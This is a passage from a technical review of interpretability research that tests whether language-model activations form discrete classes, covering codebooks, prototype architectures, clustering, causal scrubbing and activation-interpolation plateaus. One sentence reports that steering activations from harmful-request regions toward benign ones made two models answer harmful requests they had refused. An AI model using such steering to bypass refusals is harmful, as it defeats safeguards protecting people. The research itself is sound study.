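| Attention heads and MLP layers | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 128 | 95.8% |

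The researchers looked for the machine's states in the network with one code everywhere, which had scored 63.7 per cent. In its last three MLP layers, they found some codes that were active on the second digit of a particular state and others that were active on a particular digit after a particular state. As detectors of single states, the codes had an average precision of 97.1 per cent. The best single neuron for each state, set to catch the same share of cases, averaged 70.5 per cent. Each layer had only 128 neurons, too few to have one for each of the machine's 686 combinations of a state and a following digit.

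To check that the later computation used these codes, the researchers swapped the active code for one from a different state and compared the network's next-digit predictions with those it makes in that other state. Averaged over 500 random transitions, swapping the codes in the MLP layers shifted the predictions towards those for the other state. For codes that combined a state with a digit, the two sets of predictions became almost identical. Swapping a code in only one MLP layer had a much smaller effect, so testing one layer alone would have understated how much the network relied on the codes.

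The codes did not match the 100 states one for one. In higher layers, more codes covered several states, and states that shared a code tended to have similar next-digit predictions. This is expected under the functional claim, because the network can use one code for two states once it no longer has to distinguish them. A test that required exactly 100 classes at every layer would therefore count some correct merging as failure. But some codes had no discernible pattern, and the network was much less accurate than the original, so the match to the machine was far from complete.

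In language models, codebooks reduced accuracy by an amount that depended on how many codes could be active and where the codebooks were applied. The researchers fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. Without codebooks, it predicted 50.5 per cent of tokens correctly. With eight active codes per attention head, it predicted 46.7 per cent, about the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Allowing 64 codes per head raised this to 48.4 per cent, but applying codebooks to the MLP layers instead, with 100 active codes, gave only 42.5 per cent. Accuracy fell less in a one-layer model trained on children's stories, from 59.3 to 57.9 per cent with eight codes per head.

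### What retraining can and cannot establish

The codebook networks show that a transformer can do these tasks through discrete codes, but not that the original networks did, because fine-tuning changed the original parameters along with the codes. A network that had used a graded quantity could learn during fine-tuning to use a few fixed levels instead.

The researchers also froze the original network and trained only the codes, which is much closer to a prototype test. These are the results for codebooks on the attention heads. The first row gives the share of valid next states, and the other two give the share of correctly predicted tokens.

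| Task | Network retrained | Network frozen, codes trained on the task | Network frozen, codes trained to match activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-state machine | 96.4% | 58.5% | 43.4% |
| Children's stories | 57.9% | 47.1% | 51.7% |
| Wikipedia articles | 46.2% | 31.2% | 28.4% |

Much of the success on the finite-state task therefore depended on retraining, although the frozen network with codes trained on the task still did far better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. The lower frozen scores do not show that the original network had no discrete states. The codebooks replaced the outputs of every head in every layer at once, so errors could build up from layer to layer. The fitting was probably also poor. On the children's stories, codes trained to predict tokens did worse than codes trained only to match activations, which well-optimised training should avoid, and the researchers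 did not tune each variant exhaustively. This procedure did not find codes that preserved the behaviour of the whole frozen network, but that does not establish whether a single head had discrete classes.

Two architectures from 2026 build prototypes in from the start. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, introduced PRISM, which changes the final step of a transformer. PRISM compares the final activation z with a bank of learned prototypes, keeps the few most similar ones, and writes

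z = Σ aᵢpᵢ + r

where aᵢ is the similarity to prototype pᵢ and r is the remainder. The prediction is then a sum of one contribution from each active prototype and one from the remainder. Extra terms in the loss pull the prototypes and the real activations towards each other. Models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters either beat matched ordinary models or came within 2.5 percentage points of them in average accuracy on downstream tasks.

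Ley and colleagues also attached prototypes to an ordinary model that had already finished training. They used 1,024 prototypes, with 16 active at a time, and measured how close each prototype came to its most similar real activation. A score of 1 means an exact match in direction. When PRISM was trained from scratch, the average was 0.987. For prototypes attached afterwards, the best of five variants reached only 0.473, even though its cross-entropy loss was almost the same (1.249 against 1.251). Two models can predict about equally well while only one has activations close to a list of prototypes. As with the codebooks, we can't infer much about what an ordinary network does from how well a network works with built-in prototypes.

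*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes to route information, not to replace it. Its model has 32 channels in place of self-attention, each with its own prototype. A token writes to the channels in proportion to its similarity to their prototypes, and later tokens read from them in a similar way. The prototypes came to correspond to nameable concepts such as "woman". In the larger of two training set-ups, the model had a perplexity of 29.5, against 25.8 for a comparable standard transformer (lower is better). However, the channels carry weighted averages that can take any value, so the model's success is not evidence that a network can work with only a few fixed activations.

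### A known circuit in GPT-2

A better control for language models is an ordinary, unmodified network in which researchers already know what some components represent. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used a name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should answer "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified 26 attention heads that take part in this task. Some detect which name appears twice, and others use that information to avoid the repeated name and copy the other one.

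Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three labels: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. From 20,000 prompts, they computed one vector for every value of every label. The vector for "Mary comes next", for example, is the average activation over all prompts where Mary is the answer, minus the average over all prompts. They call the full set a supervised dictionary, because it uses labels that people supply. It approximates a component's activation as

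a ≈ ā + u(next name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

where ā is the overall average. Each vector is an average for a class, like the prototypes in an input-rule test, but the approximation adds three of them. Simple averages work here because the three labels vary independently. If Mary usually came first, the average for Mary would absorb part of the effect of the order. Makelov and colleagues recommend least-squares regression for such cases, since it fits all the vectors together.

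With 108 names, half of those in the dataset, a list with one prototype per combination of labels would need 108 × 107 × 2 = 23,112 entries, more than the number of prompts used for fitting. The sum needs only 108 + 108 + 2 = 218 vectors.

The sum fitted the model well. The researchers used it to edit activations, for example by subtracting the vector for one name and adding the vector for another. They compared the model's answers after these edits with its answers when given real activations from a prompt that differed only in that label. The answers matched more than 80 per cent of the time in every group of heads they tested. This figure is less impressive for the repeated name, where the unedited activations often gave the same answer. Editing is also an easier test than replacing the whole activation with the three-vector sum, because it keeps the remainder. But the model still did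 the task well when the researchers made that replacement.

Further comparisons suggest that the activations are sums. Makelov and colleagues fitted a more flexible dictionary in which each name had one vector for when it came first and another for when it came second. This dictionary should have fitted better if order affected each name differently, but it produced nearly the same approximations, and the difference between a name's two vectors pointed in a similar direction to the general difference between the two orders. They also tried labelling prompts by the first, second and third name in the sentence. A sum of three vectors approximated the model's behaviour poorly with these labels, even though they contain the same information as the original ones. The original labels therefore capture how the model divides up the information. We could not learn this from a list with one prototype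 per combination, because the list would be identical under either labelling.

Makelov and colleagues discuss one vector per combination only as a hypothetical worst case, because changing a single label would mean replacing the whole vector. They did not test such a list. Whether one class or a sum is the better description also depends on the component. The heads that copy the answer mainly output the next name, so one prototype per name should describe those outputs fairly well. The queries of one of these heads, which determine where it attends, carry all three labels, so a sum needs far fewer prototypes to describe them. The individual labels are discrete in both cases. A poor fit with a short list of prototypes could therefore mean that several discrete classes are present at once, so additive sets of prototypes are worth trying.

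The same circuit shows how a search without labels can miss classes that are present. SAEs trained on activations from this task reproduced the model's behaviour noticeably less well than the supervised dictionary did. In the queries that carry all three labels, the SAEs learned many features for individual next names but few for individual repeated names, although removing either kind of information affected the output by a similar amount. The next-name vectors were slightly longer than the repeated-name vectors. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the next-name vectors, the SAEs learned features for more of the repeated names, so the larger vectors had been keeping the SAEs from learning those features.

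The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs often split it into ten or more features with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data drawn from two round clusters. An SAE with enough randomly placed features could score better on its training objective than an ideal SAE with exactly one feature per cluster.

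## How well do prototypes reproduce activations in language models?

For most components of a language model, nobody has a list of classes to look for, so researchers fit prototypes to activations from ordinary text and measure how much of the variance they explain. In small models, a few thousand prototypes explain most of it. Researchers have less often measured how replacing activations with prototypes changes the model's behaviour, and their results suggest that the unexplained variance often affects what the model does.

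### K-means on small models

The simplest measurement comes from an informal experiment on the language model Pythia-70M. The experimenter ran k-means on 512-dimensional activations from layers 3 and 4, with about 4,000 and about 16,000 clusters. The centroids explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance. Basic SAEs with the same number of dictionary vectors did about as well, and better SAEs explained more than 90 per cent.

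The first version of these results favoured clustering more. K-means scored up to 90 per cent, which only SAEs with more than 100 active vectors could match. Another researcher trying to reproduce this got 60 per cent, or 72 per cent with the experimenter's own formula, which failed to subtract the average activation when computing the total variance. This error can greatly inflate scores. In the "graded quantity" example, a single prototype at the average should score 0 per cent, but the faulty formula would give it 68 per cent. For Pythia-70M, correcting the error changed little. The bigger problem was that the SAE scores came from a public website that defined variance explained differently. Once the experimenter scored everything the same way, k-means fell behind the better SAEs.

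A check on GPT-2 in the same discussion gave similar results. K-means with 3,072 centroids explained about 87 per cent of the variance, while an SAE with 32 active vectors explained about 95 per cent. However, the SAE's description was much longer, with about 250 bits needed just to specify the active vectors, compared with 12 bits to specify a centroid.

The experimenter acknowledged that k-means may have done well on Pythia-70M partly because the SAEs were weak. A TopK SAE that keeps only one vector can use the centroids as its dictionary, and the experimenter found that this does slightly better than k-means. So if an SAE with 20 active vectors does worse than k-means, its training failed to find a better dictionary. Massive activations could also have raised the scores if the recorded activations included them.

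These figures measure only reconstruction. The experimenter did not run either model with centroids substituted for its activations, and remarked that the effect on the model's loss matters more than reconstruction. It is also unclear how much structure a score of 80 per cent implies, because a rough, unchecked run on random data gave 70 to 85 per cent.

### A tree of clusters in a larger model

One participant in that discussion doubted that clustering would work as well on larger models, where an activation may belong to several classes at once. In 2026, another researcher tried it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model about 100 times the size of Pythia-70M. The researcher ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded the residual stream at layer 20, which gave nearly 25 million activations. They subtracted the average from each activation, scaled the result to length one, and used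 k-means to divide a sample of one million into 64 clusters. They then split every cluster in two, five times, to produce a tree with 2,048 clusters at the bottom. The scaling stops a few massive activations from dominating the squared error, but it discards any information in an activation's length.

Many of the clusters were easy to recognise. The first 64 included clusters for adjectives, verbs, nouns, place names and drug codes. The noun cluster split into physical and abstract nouns, and then into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Several clusters at the bottom of the tree contained the word "in", including one for its use after a verb, one for medical contexts and one for the start of a sentence. Other splits made less sense. When the verb cluster divided, "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared on both sides.

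To measure how coherent the clusters were, the researcher gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two sets of 20 text snippets and asked it to pick the set that came from a single cluster. The other set had one snippet from each of 20 different clusters. Guessing would be right half the time, but Gemini was right in about 97 per cent of 500 trials, and it did almost as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048. In the same test with features from an SAE, it was right about 79 per cent of the time.

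The researcher pointed out that this comparison favours clustering. The snippets were the 20 best examples of each cluster or feature, and clusters had far more candidates. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000, so its top 20 were the 0.01 per cent nearest the centroid. Each of the SAE's 65,536 features had about 39, so its top 20 included roughly half of them, many only weakly active. The 97 per cent also applies only to the core of each cluster, because the test did not check whether the other 160,000 or so activations had anything in common.

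The researcher also tested whether centroids affect what the model writes by replacing the activation at a prompt's last token with a vector in the direction of a chosen centroid. This vector kept the original activation's distance from the dataset average, so it was not quite a fixed prototype. One prompt was Java code ending in "import java". When the researcher used the centroid of a cluster containing mostly the "org" in such lines, the model continued with packages whose names begin with "org". Another prompt broke off mid-sentence after "was", and the model started a new sentence when the researcher used the centroid for sentence-ending full stops.

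These are two illustrations with no measured success rate. They also test something different from the class claim, which requires that replacing an activation with its own prototype leave the output nearly unchanged. Here the centroid came from a different cluster and was meant to change the output. A centroid could carry enough information to turn "java" into "org" but lose whatever distinguishes one occurrence of "org" from another.

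### Exemplar partitioning

Rumbelow provides measurements of both reconstruction and behaviour. Her method, exemplar partitioning, builds its list of exemplars in a single pass through the data:

1. Take a sample of activations, compute a centre μ, and convert every activation a to (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖, which keeps only its direction from the centre.
2. Measure the cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle, between pairs of activations in the sample. Set the threshold so that p per cent of pairs are closer than it.
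3. Go through a stream of new activations, adding each to the region of the nearest exemplar or, if none lies within the threshold, making it the exemplar of a new region.
4. Stop when a whole batch, usually 16,384 activations, adds no new exemplar.

The exemplars stay fixed. When Rumbelow instead updated each region's representative to the average of its members, some regions drifted towards the overall average and took in most of the stream.

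The method does not need k in advance, but the number of regions it finds depends on p and on the text, so it is not a count of the model's classes. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, the method found 203 regions with p = 10 and 20,295 with p = 1. At layer 20, with the same threshold for each type of text, it found 42 regions for computer code, 54 for mathematics problems and 89 for chat.

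The regions also depend on the order of the stream, because the first activation to arrive in an empty area becomes the exemplar. Rumbelow built dictionaries from the same data in five different orders, paired up their regions, and compared the paired averages by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.80 to 0.83 for the fifth of regions predicted to be most reproducible, based on their size and tightness, and 0.59 to 0.62 for the fifth predicted to be least reproducible. If the activations formed tight bunches separated by gaps wider than the threshold, the order would hardly matter, so many of the boundaries seem to cut through continuous areas.

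In a small experiment on what the regions tend to capture, Rumbelow wrote 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red", each with a number, a colour in brackets and a different final colour. At a coarse threshold, the method found three regions, which matched the final colour exactly. At a finer threshold, it found seven regions that almost matched the six ordered pairs of colours. When it found 29 regions, they matched neither set of labels well. No threshold produced a region for the bracketed colour alone, as one would expect from a list of regions that needs an entry for every combination.

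The best-known score for the method comes from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting whether a text contains a given concept, such as debugging tools. For each of 500 concepts, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to choose the region that best detected it and tested that region on 72 others. The score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it. A dictionary of 5,796 regions from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.937, compared with 0.911 for SAE features chosen in the same way and 0.946 for directions fitted to the labelled texts. Building the dictionary took about a thousandth as many activations as building the SAE.

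This result is only weak evidence for discrete classes. A classifier that used only which words each text contained scored 0.931, so a method can do well on this benchmark from vocabulary alone. The detector also used the graded similarity between each activation and the region's average, rather than whether the activation fell inside the region. When the exemplars replaced the averages in the same dictionary, the score fell to 0.832.

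Another test used region membership to predict properties of a text, such as its topic or language. A classifier was given the fraction of the text's tokens that fell into each region. With 203 regions, it was right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95.9 per cent for a classifier given the average of the raw activations. With 20,295 regions, it reached 90.5 per cent of the raw-activation score. Region membership therefore preserves much of the information about these properties, but this does not show that the language model can work with membership alone.

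Rumbelow tested this more directly by substituting for the residual stream at layer 12, using the dictionary with 203 regions. The replacement for an activation a was

â = μ + max((a − μ) · b, 0) b

where b is a vector of length one in the direction of the region's average, and the region is the one that makes (a − μ) · b largest. The direction comes from a fixed list, but how far to go along it comes from the real activation, as in a TopK SAE with one active vector.

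| Score | Region averages | Exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 53.1% | 49.6% |
| Loss recovered | 52.4% | 45.5% |
| KL-divergence score | 54.0% | 46.9% |

Fixed prototypes along the same directions would explain at most 53.1 per cent of the variance, since fixing their lengths can only increase the squared error. The loss recovered was 52 per cent, which is a weak result because SAEBench, the benchmark that supplied this test, uses an easy baseline that replaces the activations with zeros. The remainder therefore contained much that the later layers depend on. SAEBench also tests whether editing a representation can change one property of an entity while preserving others. The region averages scored 0.060 out of 1 on the part of this test that measures whether the intended property changes.

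These scores come from the smallest of the five dictionaries for this layer, and a larger one might do better. A short list is also hardest to use in the residual stream. In a separate experiment, shifting activations away from regions of harmful requests and towards regions of benign ones made two models answer most of the harmful requests they had refused, but this edit left the rest of each activation unchanged.

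### A region and a position within it

If one direction per region loses too much, a researcher can keep the regions and describe where each activation lies inside its region. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did this with a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that writes an activation in region i as

a ≈ pᵢ + Wᵢz

Here pᵢ is the region's centroid, the columns of Wᵢ are directions in which its activations tend to vary, and z gives the position along each direction. When z is zero, the formula gives an ordinary prototype. It resembles the formula Budd and colleagues derived.

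The researchers started with k-means centroids, then used gradient descent to adjust the centroids, the directions and the size of each region so that the model gave the recorded activations the highest possible probability. A region can be long in some directions and narrow in others, so the model doesn't always assign an activation to the region with the nearest centroid. When an activation fits several regions, the model can divide it between them in proportion to how probable each one is.

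Shafran and colleagues fitted 12 of these models to the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, at about one third and two thirds of each network's depth. Each used 100 million activations and had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. Some regions were narrow. In one, almost every activation came from the word "National", and the directions separated uses such as sports leagues, committees and historic registers. Others were broad, such as a region for film and fiction genres, where the directions separated fantasy, television series and detective stories. With more regions, most of Gemma's became narrow, but most of Llama's stayed broad even with 32,000.

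The regions do not correspond neatly to concepts, because neighbouring regions often share a theme. A language model judged whether each of 670 regions had the same theme as its three nearest neighbours. For 61 per cent, at least one neighbour did, and for 20 per cent, all three did. Emotions, for example, occupied a group of neighbouring regions, with separate ones for happiness and surprise. A single prototype may therefore represent only part of a class that people would name, and also omit distinctions within that part.

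Shafran and colleagues used two sets of tasks from a benchmark to find out which parts affect behaviour. One set concerns the continent, country or language of entities. In the other, the model answers multiple-choice questions, and the variable is the position of the correct option. For each variable, a training procedure selected the centroids and directions that seemed to carry it. The benchmark then altered the activation only through those parts and measured how often the model's answer changed as it should. For Gemma, the researchers repeated the test with only the centroids available.

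| Variable | Centroids and directions | Centroids only |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85.7% | 86% |
| Language | 64.0% | 64% |
| Country | 60.0% | 59% |
| Position of the correct option | 80% | 39% |

In the same model, discarding an activation's position within its region made no real difference for facts about entities but halved accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A plausible reason is that the regions mostly reflect the word or topic at a token, which helps to identify an entity's continent, while the correct option's place in the list varies among activations with the same word or topic.

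The test changes only selected parts of each activation, so these figures do not measure how much behaviour survives when a centroid replaces the whole activation. The 86 per cent for continents therefore does not show that the centroids contain everything the model needs to answer. The directions also did not capture everything relevant to multiple-choice questions. A supervised method, which learned from examples where the variable lies, reached 92 per cent on Gemma.

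Shafran and colleagues also steered the models by moving an activation part of the way to a centroid:

new activation = (1 − α)a + αpᵢ

With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 the centroid replaces the activation completely. The experiment generated continuations of the prompt "I think that" at 15 strengths. A language model rated each set of continuations for fluency and for how well it expressed the region's theme, and the comparison used the best setting. The centroids' median score was about twice that of SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama. Centroids are therefore good at pushing a model towards a theme. But as in the Qwen examples, the aim was to change the model's behaviour, so the scores don't measure how much of the original behaviour a centroid preserves.

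### Classes of training strings

*Beyond Self-Attention* (Pather, 2024) proposes a different kind of class for a very small transformer, which has six layers and about 10 million parameters and predicts Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. In its account, the MLP in each layer links a prompt to a class of strings from the training text. The layer then predicts the characters that followed those strings, and the final output is roughly a weighted sum of the six layers' predictions.

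For the prompt "And only l", 94 ten-character strings from the training text produced a first-layer MLP output with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to that of the prompt. All of them end in "y l", like "l gladly l" and "at Henry l". The table compares the characters that followed these strings with the model's predictions for the prompt.

| Next character | After the 94 strings | Model's prediction |
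|---|---|---|
| i | 38.9% | 43.7% |
| o | 25.0% | 20.4% |
| a | 22.2% | 19.5% |
| e | 13.9% | 16.0% |

Matches from one layer do not always predict the model's output. For "hing tremb", the first layer's matches made "e" the most likely next character, while the model gave "l" a probability of 99.9 per cent. Adding the matches from the other five layers corrected this.

Pather tested the full procedure on 20,000 prompts and compared its predictions with the model's using Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance averaged 0.17 but ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 on individual prompts. Pather also retrained the model from three other random starting points. These equally good models differed from the original by about 0.11 on average, somewhat less than the approximation did.

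The test was lenient in some respects. The prompts came from the training text, so each prompt matched itself and its own continuation contributed to the prediction. Pather also tuned the six similarity thresholds and six weights by hand. Raising the first layer's threshold above 0.95 made the prediction for "And only l" worse. Pather took results like this to mean that some layers use broad classes, but a stricter threshold also leaves fewer strings for estimating the frequencies.

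The weights raise a further doubt. The fifth layer has a weight of 6, while the first, second and sixth have weights of 0.01. Yet when Pather removed the MLP's output from one layer at a time, removing the first layer's shifted the model's predictions by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.13 to 0.19 for the other layers. This might be because later layers depend on the first layer's output, but in that case the model is not simply adding up six separate predictions.

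The procedure also has no fixed list of classes, because every prompt gets its own set of similar strings and these sets can overlap. Pather never put a prototype into the network, but showed that similar MLP outputs tend to go with similar continuations, which could be true whether the later layers used a class or the exact activation. A separate check tested whether the MLP outputs pointed towards the characters that the procedure predicted. By the chosen criterion, they did so for 82 per cent of prompts in the last layer and 50 per cent in the first, against about 21 and 16 per cent by chance. Pather considered this supportive but inconclusive.

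### Reconstruction and behaviour

The k-means scores for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 measure only reconstruction. The other results involve behaviour, but they differ in whether anyone changed the network's activations and in how much of the real activation remained.

| Result | Reconstruction | Behaviour | What remained of the real activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on Pythia-70M | 72–87% of variance | Not measured | No substitution |
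| K-means on GPT-2 | About 87% of variance | Not measured | No substitution |
| Cluster tree in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Not measured | Two examples, no success rate | Its distance from the average |
| Rumbelow, 203 regions | 53% of variance | 52% of loss recovered | Its length along the region's direction |
| Shafran and colleagues, centroids only | Not part of this test | 59–86% on facts, 39% on option position | Everything outside the selected parts |
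| Pather | Not measured | Average distance of 0.17 from the model's predictions | No substitution |

Rumbelow's substitution comes closest to a full prototype test, and it preserved the model's behaviour poorly. We can't use it to estimate the effect of substituting the k-means centroids, because the models, layers and numbers of prototypes differ. We also can't infer that effect from variance explained, which has no fixed relationship to the language model's loss. Gao and colleagues' SAEs, for example, improved on earlier designs more in loss than in squared error. The 13 per cent of variance that k-means missed in GPT-2 could therefore be mostly noise, or contain distinctions that the later layers depend on.

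## Do later layers respond to the class or to the exact activation?

Neither a plot of the activations nor a reconstruction score shows whether later layers use only the class, because those layers may apply a threshold to a smooth quantity or use small differences within a tight cluster. Substituting prototypes tests this, but a low score on this test could mean either that differences within a class matter or that the network responds badly to a vector it never normally produces. Researchers have therefore developed tests that swap real activations or move gradually from one to another.

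### Swapping activations within a class

Suppose the proposed rule puts two inputs, x and x′, in the same class. The researcher runs the network on x but replaces the component's activation with the one from x′. If later layers use only the class, then

g(x, f(x′)) ≈ g(x, f(x)) whenever c(x) = c(x′)

The researcher repeats the swap for many pairs and measures how much the outputs change. Swaps between different classes serve as a control, because within-class swaps would also leave the output unchanged if later layers did not use the component.

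The "discrete classes" months would fail this test if the later network used only the sum of the two numbers. March and November are in the same bunch, but swapping them would change the output because their sums are 4.9 and 5.1. Swapping November with May, which is in a different bunch, would change nothing because both sum to 5.1.

To compare this with a prototype test, write each activation as its prototype plus a remainder, r(x). For two inputs in the same class,

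f(x′) = p(c(x)) + r(x′)

A swap therefore keeps the prototype and exchanges the remainder, while prototype substitution deletes it. This makes the swap a stricter test when later layers use the remainder. In the "graded quantity" example, the three colder months are at positions 0, 1 and 2. Replacing each position with the average gives a mean squared error of 2/3, while replacing each with the position of a randomly chosen member gives 4/3.

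A swap can also succeed where a centroid fails. For example, the activations for cold months might be spread evenly around a circle centred on the origin, with those for warm months at the centre, and later layers might output "coat" when the activation is long enough. Swapping the activations of any two cold months doesn't change the output. But the average of the cold months is at the centre, so substituting it always gives "no coat". The centroid fails here even though the classes are real, and the activation for any single cold month would have correctly given "coat".

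Swaps can still produce artificial effects, because the exchanged activation comes from x′ while the rest of the network still carries information about x, and the two may conflict. The researcher also has to propose the classes first, and may miss the actual structure by testing the wrong ones. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* raises this problem for a closely related family of methods.

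### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) extends the swap test from one component to an explanation of a whole computation. The researcher writes the explanation as a simple calculation and matches each of its steps to a part of the network. Each step divides the inputs into classes, where two inputs are in the same class if they give that step the same value.

Suppose the explanation is that component A records whether the first number in the input is above 3, component B records whether the second is, and component D combines them to record whether either is. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), A's activation can come from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. B's activation cannot, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. The algorithm makes all the permitted replacements together:

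1. Choose a random input and start from the network's output.
2. For each part that feeds into the current one and has a role in the explanation, choose a random input that gives the matching step the same value.
3. For parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, use activations from any random input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 further back, using the newly chosen inputs, until reaching the raw input.
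5. Run the network forward with these mixed activations and measure its average loss.

Redwood Research gave three reasons for using real activations instead of zeros or averages. Zeros and averages can put the network in a state it never normally reaches, and they can change its measured performance unpredictably. They also remove variation that the network may depend on, even when that variation carries no relevant information about the input. Causal scrubbing preserves the variation but breaks its connection to the particular input.

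The basic method is hard to apply to graded quantities because it only allows swaps between inputs with exactly the same value, and few inputs may share one. Redwood Research met this problem in a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. One attention head appeared to record the proportion of opening parentheses. The researchers wrote the head's output as a function of that proportion plus a remainder, and replaced only the remainder with one from another input. The same approach would work for prototypes. Replacing f(x) with p(c(x)) + r(x′), where r(x′) is the remainder from an input x′ of any class, tests whether the remainder is irrelevant without deleting it.

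Redwood Research tested three claims about the parenthesis checker, using a scale where 100 per cent is the network's normal loss and 0 per cent is its loss with the correct answers shuffled. Testing the first and second claims together gave a score of 88 per cent, the first and third 84 per cent, and all three 72 per cent. The full test could combine activations from 51 inputs in one run. Redwood Research concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways, though a single score for so many replacements does not show which classes were wrong.

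In a two-layer language model, the first explanation of induction heads recovered only 35 per cent. A revised explanation, which allowed information to travel along more paths and let the heads compare three consecutive tokens, recovered 86 per cent.

Swaps also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. If we leave September out of the six months, the cold months are exactly those whose names contain the letter r. The explanations "cold" and "contains r" then allow the same swaps, so they get the same score.

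### Moving gradually between activations

An interpolation test does not require a full set of proposed classes. The researcher takes the activations A and B from two inputs and substitutes

a(α) = A + α(B − A)

for values of α from 0 to 1. If later layers respond to two classes, the output should stay nearly constant, change sharply at a border, and stay nearly constant again. If they respond to a graded quantity, it should change steadily.

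The measure of output has to be continuous, because the model's most likely next token always changes abruptly, even if the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Janiak and colleagues therefore measured how far the last layer's activation moved from its original value as they replaced the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token, in 50 steps. For one pair of prompts, "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "was in", the distance curve had two plateaus separated by a jump. The gap between the scores for the two most likely next tokens changed in much the same way.

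The researchers then used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, with models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the OLMo and Qwen2 families. The curves were nearly straight in untrained OLMo models and became steeper as training progressed. Larger models had steeper curves than smaller ones. The researchers saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. They call the areas of nearly constant output "stable regions".

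These regions appear to be much larger than polytopes, the pieces of activation space where a network of piecewise linear units follows a single linear formula. The path between two dissimilar prompts usually crossed one visible border between regions. But hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer changed sign along that path, which indicates that it crossed many polytope borders.

Straight curves are harder to interpret. When the prompts differed only in ending with "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the curve was almost straight, and Janiak and colleagues inferred that the two activations probably lay in the same region. But a graded quantity would also give a straight line. The researchers divided each curve by the total change from A to B, so a small drift within one class looks the same as a large, steady change. Reporting the total change as well would distinguish the two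 cases.

Moving in a straight line from A to B can exaggerate a jump. If A and B are equally long and at right angles, the midpoint is 71 per cent as long as either, and the direction turns twice as fast there as at the ends. Transformers rescale their activations, so later layers may respond mainly to direction. This effect can't explain the plateaus by itself, because the untrained models rescale activations too. Later experiments reduce the problem by moving along an arc instead.

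### Where the plateaus come from

In a 2025 experiment on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, researchers traced how plateaus develop. They moved the activation along an arc at one layer and recorded the results at each later layer. The plateaus became flatter and the border between them sharper with every layer. Starting at a later layer made the plateaus less pronounced, mainly because fewer layers remained.

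To find out which components produced the plateaus, the experimenters froze one type at a time. They set the output of every attention layer to its average over the interpolation steps, so that only the MLP outputs could vary. The plateaus barely changed, but they disappeared when the experimenters froze the MLP outputs instead. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without its usual rescaling step still had nearly identical plateaus, which suggests that a trained network can produce them without that step.

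The experimenters also measured how strongly each MLP's output responds to small changes in its input. The response peaked at the border and was weaker on either side. Each layer thus pulls activations on the same side closer together relative to those on opposite sides, and the effects of successive layers roughly multiply. For example, if each layer shrinks a difference by 10 per cent, about 12 per cent remains after 20 layers.

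Whether a component seems to encode classes can depend on where we measure the response. The next layer may respond smoothly to an activation even though the final output hardly changes until the activation crosses a border. Anyone claiming that a component encodes classes should specify which later result the class is supposed to determine. The experiment mainly used illustrative pairs of prompts, and some pairs had no plateau.

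### Distinct classes or general error tolerance?

A plateau around an activation could also mean that the network tolerates small errors of any kind. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) began with that idea in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. A network that stores more features than it has dimensions should have some interference between them, and might learn to suppress the resulting noise. In GPT-2 small, they rotated real activations in random directions, keeping their length constant. The output hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones had no such plateau.

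These plateaus fit the theory of noise suppression, but Heimersheim and Mendel warned that GPT-2 may simply behave oddly on unusual activations. A reader of their report pointed out that plateaus should appear even without such interference, provided the model behaves correctly on normal inputs and reads information along particular directions. Neither explanation requires a small number of classes, since every activation could have its own small area of tolerance.

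In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved around a circle that passed through two activations and measured how fast the output of several layers changed. Between pairs of real activations, the speed rose to a peak, which they call a barrier. Artificial activations with matching statistics also lay in areas where the output changed slowly, but pairs of them usually shared one area with no barrier between them. In a test on 128 new pairs, barrier height distinguished real from artificial pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

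The barriers suggest that the layers separate real activations, which general tolerance alone would not explain. But most of the randomly chosen pairs had a barrier between them, and if nearly every activation has its own area, a short list of prototypes cannot cover them all. A test of proposed classes would need to compare barriers between members of the same class with barriers between members of different classes. Janiak and colleagues come closer to this with their similar and dissimilar prompts.

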